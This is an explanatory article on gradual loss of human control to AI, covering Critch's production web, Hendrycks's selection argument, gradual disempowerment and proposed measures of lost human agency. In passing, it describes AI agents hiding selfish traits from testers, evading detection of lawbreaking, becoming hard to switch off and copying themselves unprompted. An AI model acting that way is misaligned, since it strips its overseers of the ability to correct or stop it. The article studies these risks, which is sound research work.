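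## Accounts in which competition selects for automation

People might not resist automation because companies that did would go out of business. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this explanation since 2020. In his account, humanity can lose power even if no AI system seeks it and no person intends that outcome. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI produce at lower cost and take customers from companies that refuse, until only automated companies remain.

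Critch's 2020 report with David Krueger treated unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction. Critch turned the idea into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold it in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks.

### The production web

In the story, several technology companies sell software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and it takes over much of the management work, sometimes including the chief executive's. Another version does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

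Most workers leave with generous severance pay, and in the 2023 version the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they quickly fall behind because they can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company fails or automates fully.

Automated companies also close deals faster, so they come to prefer trading with one another. Eventually a group of them can supply everything its members need: materials, property, construction, utilities, freight, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch and Russell call this group a "production web". Because its members buy from and sell to one another, it can run without human workers or human buyers. They compare it to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and may poison swimmers as a side effect.

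For a time, the web of companies also sells to people, at prices so low that it is hard to object. Critch notes that competition law focuses on harm to consumers, which is difficult to show when goods are cheap. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that the companies aren't serving people, people depend on the web for basic needs and its facilities are well defended. The web then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell think that even an orderly shutdown would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine.

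Competition explains why companies automate much better than it explains why an automated company's goals would differ from its owners', and the harm depends on that difference. A fully automated company could join the production web, produce as efficiently as any other member and still spend its profits on whatever its shareholders wanted. Shareholders lose control in these stories because the companies pursue goals that nobody can read. Those goals are encoded in large networks of numbers, which developers tuned to imitate successful business decisions when the software was new. The AI doesn't have to plot against people, but its goals do have to differ from its owners' in ways that matter once people are no longer useful as customers.

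### Why replacing one company changes nothing

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, says that in such cases the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulation and unions, explains more than the choices of particular firms do.

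Critch tells the production web story in several versions, and humanity dies out in all of them. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the original, the automated companies abandon ordinary banks for being too slow. In a later version, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance, which is similar to what MacInnes and co-authors argue about competing states.

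If a government closed the most aggressive company in the web, or engineers gave that company perfectly benevolent goals that made it slower, its customers would turn to the next-cheapest supplier, which would grow into its place. Critch calls competitive pressure a control loop because it keeps pushing production towards whatever is faster, much as a thermostat keeps returning a room to the same temperature. He thinks people will probably need both to try to give every AI system and company strong preferences against pushing humans aside and to reduce the pressure itself. Changing the whole group's behaviour may even be easier than changing one member's.

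The different versions show what robustness would mean, but they aren't evidence that real economies have it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. Critch also assumes in every version that governments fall behind, and says that it doesn't matter how or when this happens, only that it eventually does. Readers who expect regulators to keep up, perhaps with AI of their own, will find little reason here to change their minds.

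### Critch's forecast of extinction

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance that they would survive that stage but gradually hand control of the Earth to AI, then die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He calls this second route "industrial dehumanisation". He placed 40 of its 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

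Critch confirmed to a commenter that the two figures don't overlap, so his total is 85%. By his figures, if people avoided the earlier loss of control, their chance of dying out through industrial dehumanisation would be 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%.

These are personal judgements, and they rest on Critch's view that some people will knowingly tolerate an economy without humans, a factor the production web stories leave out. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to do so, gaining power from that economy until AI replaces them too. He calls this attitude "successionism" and, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, believes that more than 1% of AI developers hold it, and perhaps as many as 10%. Because his forecast includes people who accept human extinction, it can't be read as an estimate of what competition alone would do.

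One commenter replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder problem would be agreeing that it was coming. Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. He has gone into healthcare himself. Another commenter asked how people could protect such industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some of that power to avoid extinction.

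### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated and which don't mention genes:

- Variation means that individuals differ. Companies will adapt AI agents to different tasks and give them different rules.
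- Retention means that later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and AI agents can imitate one another.
- Differential fitness means that some variants spread more than others. Companies will copy the agents that seem to work best.

Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. If every copy is exact, the equation reduces to Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ w̄, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Suppose that half of all AI agents break the law when they can get away with it and leave 1.2 copies each, while the others leave one. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the lawbreakers' share rises by about 4.5 percentage points in one generation.

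Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread. By "selfish" he means behaviour that propagates an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent that tries only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that tries to obey it, so it will tend to perform better. An agent that runs half of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one with a single small job. Biological evolution usually needs many human lifetimes to change a species, but AI systems could go through several generations in minutes.

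He also thinks competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that overtook such programs are more capable and much harder to understand.

### Whether developers choose which traits survive

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People decide which dogs reproduce, and in many breeds they have favoured meekness and obedience and killed aggressive animals. AI developers have similar control over which systems they copy, change or discard. GPT-5 did not emerge from uncontrolled competition between GPT-4 and other models. On their reading, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to cover breeding,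 but then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

Hendrycks had anticipated this in an appendix. He argues that developers do choose which traits their systems have, but that competition from rivals limits their choices. If removing selfish traits makes a product less competitive, another developer can sell a version that keeps them. An agent that understands how people are testing it might also hide those traits.

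Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. But both industries had strict regulation and liability laws, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well. They add that a "domesticated" AI system need not be safe, since an army could select for lethality.

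The argument continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, objected that users, hobbyists and criminals also select AI systems, and may favour traits that the original developer tried to remove. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three critics argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues think this may be close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry expects it to happen at some point but thinks defenders would keep such systems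 in check, as they do computer viruses.

This objection weakens Hendrycks's argument more than Critch's. If developers breed perfectly obedient AI, companies have even more reason to replace workers with it. Obedience would keep the companies' owners in charge, which removes one cause of harm in the production web, but it wouldn't slow automation.

An experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, supports part of each side's case. They gave twenty AI agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid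 one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent writing 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones.

Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalised errors, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The second market didn't penalise accuracy, but the agents that survived there wrote less, and the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or had any memory, so none could have planned this. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, which makes it unlikely that the copying process caused the fall.

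Selection produced a harmful trait that nobody had asked for, as Hendrycks would expect. Paying for accuracy also produced accuracy, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But these markets bankrupted weak agents within a few rounds, and weak competitors usually survive longer in real markets.

### How much depends on the size of the advantage

Critch's stories give no growth rates, so it is worth working out how much they matter. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that companies which delegate their decisions to AI start with 1% of a market. Their sales grow by 30% a year and everyone else's by 5%. At the start, the delegating companies sell 1 unit for every 99 that the others sell. Each year this ratio grows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24. They reach half the market when the ratio is one to one, after *t* years:

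*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 21.5

After ten years, they would still have less than 8% of the market, and most people might not notice a trend. Once they reached half, they would take another 21.5 years to reach 99%.

If the delegating companies grow by 10% a year instead, still twice as fast as the rest, they need about 99 years to reach half the market. At 6%, they need about 485. As with Bostrom's hobbyists, any permanent advantage eventually wins, but few business advantages last for centuries, and a society has far more opportunity to respond in 99 years than in 21.5. A tax or safety rule could therefore make a large difference even if it removed only part of the advantage. The calculation also leaves out companies that copy their faster-growing rivals, which would shorten these times.

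The argument works only if handing decisions to AI gives companies a large advantage beyond that of using AI. If companies where people use AI but still make the important decisions can grow almost as fast as companies where AI makes them, competition gives little reason to remove those people. Critch and Hendrycks both expect that human decision-makers will come to slow companies down enough to put them at a disadvantage, but neither measures how large the disadvantage would be.

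### When competition doesn't favour automation

A monopolist can keep its human managers without losing customers to a cheaper rival, although it may still replace them to raise profits. Hendrycks imagines a company called OpenMind that invents human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to develop it. Its trustworthy researchers then shape how nearly all AI behaves. He considers this scenario highly improbable, and such a monopoly would make everyone dependent on a few people staying trustworthy.

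Regulation can remove the penalty for restraint if it binds every competitor. Critch and Russell use the example of lead in food, where a single contaminated meal does no noticeable harm but years of them can damage mental health. Because the US limits apply to all food companies, one that follows them doesn't lose sales to one that ignores them. Critch and Russell propose comparable testing for algorithms, and an institution that would watch how automated companies interact worldwide and check whether people could still shut them down. The institution would have to cover many countries, since companies could otherwise move to those with looser rules, as they do in Critch's story about the banks.

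Customers can also reverse the selection by paying more for companies they trust. In the illustration, if distrust cut the delegating companies' growth to 3% a year while the rest still grew by 5%, the delegating companies' share would halve roughly every 36 years. This works for airlines partly because crashes are widely reported and people learn which airline was involved. If a company gradually stopped depending on people, its customers might not find out, and the main change they noticed could be lower prices.

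## Gradual disempowerment of people in the economy, culture and the state

Critch's production web is mostly about companies, and culture and government play minor roles. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud covered all three in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people largely because they could not run without people, and that AI may end this dependence. They presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at a leading machine learning conference that July.

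### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and by supplying work and thought that the systems can't do without.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
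4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The first claim is about averages. Economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in its profile of the problem that the human population has grown under them, and people have become richer and lived longer.

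The argument depends much more on the second and third claims. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence "explicit alignment" and the influence that comes from being needed "implicit alignment". A city's bus drivers, for example, have both, because they can vote against the mayor and they can stop driving. If the city buys driverless buses, the drivers keep their votes, but the mayor no longer has to worry about a strike.

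Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every known society has had it. Past regimes seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still needed people to farm, fight and keep records, which gave people some influence over even brutal governments. Kulveit and colleagues add that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that could use machines for the work people did wouldn't be constrained in this way.

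The summary of "Gradual Disempowerment" makes a stronger claim, that institutions have stayed aligned only because they needed people. This is harder to defend than the second claim, which gives voting and buying a role of their own. If votes could hold a government to account even when it needed nothing from its voters, people could lose their jobs to AI without losing control of the state. Much of the argument about each domain is therefore meant to show that explicit influence, such as voting and buying, depends on the implicit influence people have because institutions need them.

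The fourth claim explains why obedient AI wouldn't be enough. A gambling company already earns more when some of its customers can't stop playing. Suppose it asks an AI system to raise revenue, and the system does so by working out which customers are most vulnerable and when to send each of them an offer. The AI has followed its instructions, but the customers are worse off. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

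### The economy

In the United States, about 60% of income is payment for work, and consumption makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP). Wages pay for much of that consumption. A worker who loses a job to AI therefore loses influence over both employers, who no longer need the worker's labour, and shops, which have less reason to stock what the worker would have bought.

Most of the remaining 40% or so of income goes to people who own businesses and property, who could keep spending even if wages disappeared. The economy would then still respond to human customers, but to far fewer of them, because wealth is spread much less evenly than work.

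Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may break this pattern because it could also do the jobs workers would move to. This assumption also matters for the wage model behind their first figure. They give four reasons why companies would adopt AI.

The most familiar mechanism is competitive pressure, which Critch and Hendrycks also emphasise. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board trying to change direction against its AI system's advice, and the share price plummeting because the system's strategy was better.

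AI is also easier to scale up than human labor. Each human accountant needs years of training, but a company with one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies of it as soon as it has enough computers. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that don't depend on hiring.

Gaps in regulation and tax law give employers another reason to replace workers with AI. Employers have to follow rules on wages, safety and working hours, and usually pay taxes on top of wages, while few such rules or charges apply to AI. Suppose that a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays another $10,000 in payroll taxes and insurance. An AI system that does the same work for $55,000 costs more than the worker's wage, but switching to it still saves the company $5,000. Without the added charges, the worker would cost less than the AI, and a legislature could change those charges.

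The last reason is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, which makes the replacement more likely. If students think that software will soon read medical scans, fewer of them will train as radiologists. Hospitals may then run short of radiologists and buy the software, even if it is still worse than a radiologist at reading scans.

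### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, customs, stories and art. Until recently, an idea could spread only if people took it up and passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a need for human hosts. They compare ideas to parasites, which do badly if they kill their hosts too quickly. Similarly, the Shakers, a Christian sect whose members were celibate, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out.

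This limit is loose. It didn't prevent ideologies that led to millions of deaths, and an idea can do great harm to outsiders while its believers thrive. But no culture could survive without living people, and most long-lived traditions have had to leave their followers able to eat, cooperate and raise children.

AI changes this because it can take part at every stage. It can write a song, choose which listeners hear it and learn from their reactions what to write next. It can also be the audience. If AI agents read one another's reports, recommend them and train on them, an idea could become widespread even if no person finds it useful or can even understand it. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to companionship. An AI friend or partner is cheap and always available. People have learned to some extent to distrust advertisements, but they have had little time to develop habits that protect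 them from an AI companion's influence.

AI-written culture would not necessarily be harmful. People would still choose much of what they watch and read, and an AI system that helps someone write a better song may add to that person's influence. But if culture did turn against people's interests, it could go further than before, because the old limit would no longer apply.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a policy framework for this domain. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as one of three interacting systems, but *Memetic Capture* argues that the whole process starts in culture, because people form values there that they later apply to politics and business. On this account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. It says that social media algorithms have already shown this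 effect across whole societies by radicalising political debate and shifting elections, but the work it cites dates from 2014, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. The process could also start outside culture, for example if a government automated its army for military reasons while its citizens' values stayed the same.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each group can withhold money or cooperation. A government that ruins its citizens' livelihoods has less income to tax. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who expects this has reason not to give the order. Officials can delay a policy, leak it to the press or refuse to carry it out.

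AI could weaken each of these constraints. A few highly automated companies might pay most of a country's taxes, and the government's budget would then no longer depend on whether most citizens were healthy or educated. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Autonomous weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and software could process benefits, permits and prosecutions without clerks who might object.

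Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want to automate administration and the military for ordinary reasons. Automated administration would be cheaper and often better, and a state that kept human soldiers might lose a war to one that didn't. Citizens could welcome much of this automation, for example because they would get permits faster.

Elections could continue throughout, and voters could still reject politicians who neglected them. But this protects voters only if the losers leave office. A president who loses has to leave partly because officials, soldiers and police would stop cooperating if the president stayed. If machines carried out the president's orders instead, voters would need some other way to enforce the result.

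Engineers could try to build that in. An automated army might refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened young soldiers do, and software could apply a court's ruling immediately. This deliberate design would replace implicit alignment, but it would protect citizens only if the government that bought the system couldn't later change it, and the government would have obvious reasons to try. So the argument about the state is strongest where AI serves the executive alone, and weakest where courts, legislatures and independent inspectors also control how the systems work.

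### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people hold a shrinking share of power but may be richer and safer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably secure what they need.

The economic case is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that people's total income grows by 3% a year after inflation, while the whole economy, including automated companies that trade mainly with one another, grows by 15%. These figures are invented. After 20 years:

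- People's income is 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81 times what it was.
- The economy is 1.15²⁰ ≈ 16.4 times as large.
- People's share of the economy is 1.81 ÷ 16.4, or about 11% of what it was.

*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025) includes an objection collected from readers that prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. People are 81% richer in this example, which supports the objection. It may well be right for things that AI can make cheaply, but nobody can make much more land. If the economy kept spending the same fraction of its money on land, land prices would rise about 16.4-fold, and people's income would buy only about 11% as much land as before. Anyone who needed to buy or rent a home or a farm would then be disempowered in absolute as well as relative terms.

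Douglas also lists the objection that people could keep pace by owning a little of everything, as index fund investors do. Someone who owns a thousandth of every company and reinvests the proceeds would still own about a thousandth after the companies had grown sixteenfold. This could protect people who have savings, if courts keep enforcing their claims. Douglas expects that property rights won't hold by default if AI does most of the work, and complains that many existing models assume they will.

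In culture, relative disempowerment might mean that AI systems produce and circulate most writing and music for purposes that few people understand, while people still enjoy their own. It would become absolute if the dominant culture worked against people, for example by spreading the view that keeping them alive was a waste of resources. In politics, relative disempowerment might mean that citizens live safely under laws too complex for them to understand or change. It would become absolute if the state no longer protected their property, freedom or lives.

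80,000 Hours is less sure than Kulveit and colleagues that gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if people remained comfortable. It notes that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems manage society expertly and people flourish. But that comfort would depend on the systems' goodwill, because people would have no way to restore it if they lost it.

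*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have from whether they could regain it. As shorthand, it rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and treats a low score as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of raising it. The scale has no agreed unit and does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a society in which everyone has some influence or one in which a small elite has nearly all of it.

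### How protecting people in one domain can weaken them in another

If AI weakened people in only one domain, they could use the others to recover. Workers who lost their bargaining power could vote for higher taxes on AI companies, and campaigners could shame companies that dismissed their staff. Kulveit and colleagues think this will be difficult because the companies can influence politics and culture too. As automated companies grow richer, they can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which could win them looser regulation and make them richer still.

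Even a successful policy can leave people more vulnerable. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. Nobody goes hungry, and people can still influence the economy by choosing what to buy. But their income now depends on the government, which no longer needs them as workers or taxpayers. If it treats them badly, they can't go on strike or look for another job, as they could with a bad employer. The policy solves an economic problem by relying on the state to remain trustworthy under much less pressure to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another.

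In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described how politics might change as a result. If state payments were people's only income, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many might become something like full-time activists. They might also have to compete with AI for resources. The resources that support one person could perhaps run millions of simulated beings designed to be more sympathetic and morally admirable, and spending those resources on a "legacy human" might come to seem irresponsible.

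Citizens might be less exposed if a constitution guaranteed their payments from the state, or if they owned shares in AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that constitutions and property rights also need someone to enforce them. That has always been true, yet some countries have kept both for centuries. Their argument requires that enforcement depended throughout that time on people being needed, which is plausible for soldiers and police but harder to show for judges.

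*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives another reason why governments might not act in time. Politicians rush to provide emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses, but the slow loss of people's economic role gets little attention because it causes no comparable crisis in any particular year. The paper predicts that, over about 30 years, democratic procedures would survive while decisions became too complicated for voters to follow.

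The fifth claim, that failures spread between systems, doesn't by itself show that things will get steadily worse. Repairs can spread too, as when journalists expose a scandal, voters demand a law and companies change what they sell. Jedlička complains that gradual accounts include only the harmful loops. To answer this, Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI strengthens the harmful loops more than the helpful ones. Their examples make this plausible but don't measure the difference.

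### Remedies, and why there is no plan yet

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But they believe people can still intervene, and they suggest several places to start.

Governments could limit AI's influence by reserving certain decisions for people, or by taxing revenue from AI and using the money to support human participation. In the earlier example, a tax of more than $5,000 on the AI system would make the human worker cheaper again, until the price of AI fell further. Social norms could also discourage people from replacing one another with AI in some roles. But these measures are costly, and a country that adopts them may lose business to countries that don't. Douglas considers such red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

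People could also gain better means of influence. Democratic procedures could become faster and harder to subvert, and the law could require developers to keep their systems understandable. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for the person to follow. A good delegate would let people keep up, but they would have to judge it mostly by its results and its own reports, so Christiano's worry about systems that learn to produce whatever looks good applies here too.

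Their most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people, companies and AI systems serving human values. Douglas calls the goal a "friendly Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, meaning a collective power that is neither too strong nor absent. He would like a formal theory that could explain, for instance, why the US Constitution has not led to complete centralisation of power. He argues that giving individuals more votes wouldn't be enough, because society also shapes what people vote for, and they sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. His best guess is that people will have to wait for well-behaved early forms of AGI to work out such a theory, in which case the remedy would depend on delegating a very important question to AI.

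Douglas also warns that competition is only part of the problem, though Critch's stories might lead readers to treat it as the whole. A single world government could stop companies and countries from undercutting one another, but its officials would still flatter superiors, build coalitions and buy votes. Some technologies, such as addictive drugs, can harm people without giving anyone a competitive advantage. A treaty that ended the race between AI companies would therefore remove only one cause of gradual disempowerment.

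A more immediate proposal is to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. For example, developers could compete on tests of how well a person and an AI system perform together. A commenter on Douglas's post doubted that this would help, since full automation would still arrive soon afterwards. Douglas agreed that full automation probably would, but thought the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone was an especially good time to prepare, and so worth extending. The commenter also said they could not form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. If specialists can't agree on what the process consists of, governments will struggle to write rules against it.

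### Measuring the loss of influence

The idea has since reached a wider audience. Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on stable societies after AGI in July 2025, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. By October 2026, CBS News had told general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) that gradual disempowerment might be the hardest scenario to stop. Researchers have also started to look for ways to detect it.

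In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision whenever they agree, and it is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

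A seven-member board that decides by majority shows how this works. Any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 35 such coalitions. All 35 are entirely human if all the members are people, but replacing one person with an AI system leaves only 15. Replacing a second leaves five, and replacing a third leaves one, so the four remaining people can outvote the AI members only if they all agree. After a fourth replacement, people can't decide anything without an AI member's support, so the three seats they still hold (43%) make their position look much stronger than it is.

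Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when an organisation uses automation to reduce the number of people making a decision. Under agenda control, an AI system has no vote but shapes which options people see, so counting the members of coalitions wouldn't reveal its influence. For example, an all-human hiring committee might choose freely among five candidates after software has rejected the other 500. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest route because people don't know about the options they never see.

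In the model, the process ends when there is only one minimal coalition and it can decide everything. A human dictatorship would also meet this definition, so anyone using it to detect a loss of human agency has to check who is in the coalition. Real decisions are also less clearly defined than board votes. Several departments may shape a government policy without any rule for whose agreement is enough.

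Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test their ability to return decisions to people if necessary. RAND reports that work has begun on "agency audits". These would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether a model could assist a cyberattack.

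Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These figures are hard to interpret alone. A doctor who accepts 98% of an AI system's recommendations may be approving them without reading them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same difficulty about AI adoption in general, since a programmer who uses AI for every line of code may have gained influence over the result. It suggests testing human supervisors with some cases they should reject. The doctor's high approval rate is reassuring if the doctor catches 19 of 20 planted errors, but not if the doctor catches only two. One reader added that such tests would miss failures caused by the institution, such as when a supervisor notices an error but keeps quiet for fear of legal liability.

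The lack of good measures is more pressing in military use, because commanders might give up control in steps too small for anyone to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even in this field, researchers still need a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment. It recommends studies that follow military systems over time and more research on the kinds of thinking that people still do better than AI.

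### Evidence from conversations with AI

Douglas and Duvenaud have also worked with two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, on a form of disempowerment that affects individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using a privacy-preserving tool. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

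Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so most of their figures describe a potential for harm.

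Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users approved of these cases more often than of the average conversation. This matters because developers use people's preferences to train AI. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like so that developers can train an assistant on its scores. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

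Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition at work. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will probably compete with people who don't. If the AI users win because they are faster, but let AI make the value judgements in what they produce, human values could lose influence over the economy and culture while people still hold the jobs. They offer this as a possibility. They could not test it with their data, which consisted of single conversations, because that would require following what people produce with AI over months or years.

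## Accumulating harm and the view of AI as a normal technology

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many limited harms could together weaken society until a shock it would once have survived destroyed it. Analysts usually keep small harms, such as a user's regret at sending a personal message that a chatbot wrote, apart from existential risks, which Kasirzadeh thinks is a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also worry about ordinary harms building up, but they doubt that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

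### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar story in which a superintelligence suddenly causes a catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until some event triggers a collapse that society can't undo. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

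Decisive and accumulative catastrophes can both end suddenly, but they have different causes. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system reaches almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop at each step. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each disrupt only some parts of society, and the damage from one disruption makes the next harder to repair.

Kasirzadeh's account, in which the economy and the state stop running, also differs from gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which both may run very well but no longer serve people. A government watching for bank failures and blackouts might therefore see an accumulative catastrophe coming but miss gradual disempowerment.

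### How gradual damage produces a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. It traces how a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to systems that depend on that model. The disturbance may grow as it spreads, either because each failure overloads another part or because its effects feed back and worsen the original problem. Past some threshold, the whole network can change abruptly.

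The analysis covers the economy, politics and the military. In one of Kasirzadeh's political examples, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a simple one shows why a threshold matters. Suppose that each failure causes *b* further failures on average. As long as *b* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of

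1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *b*)

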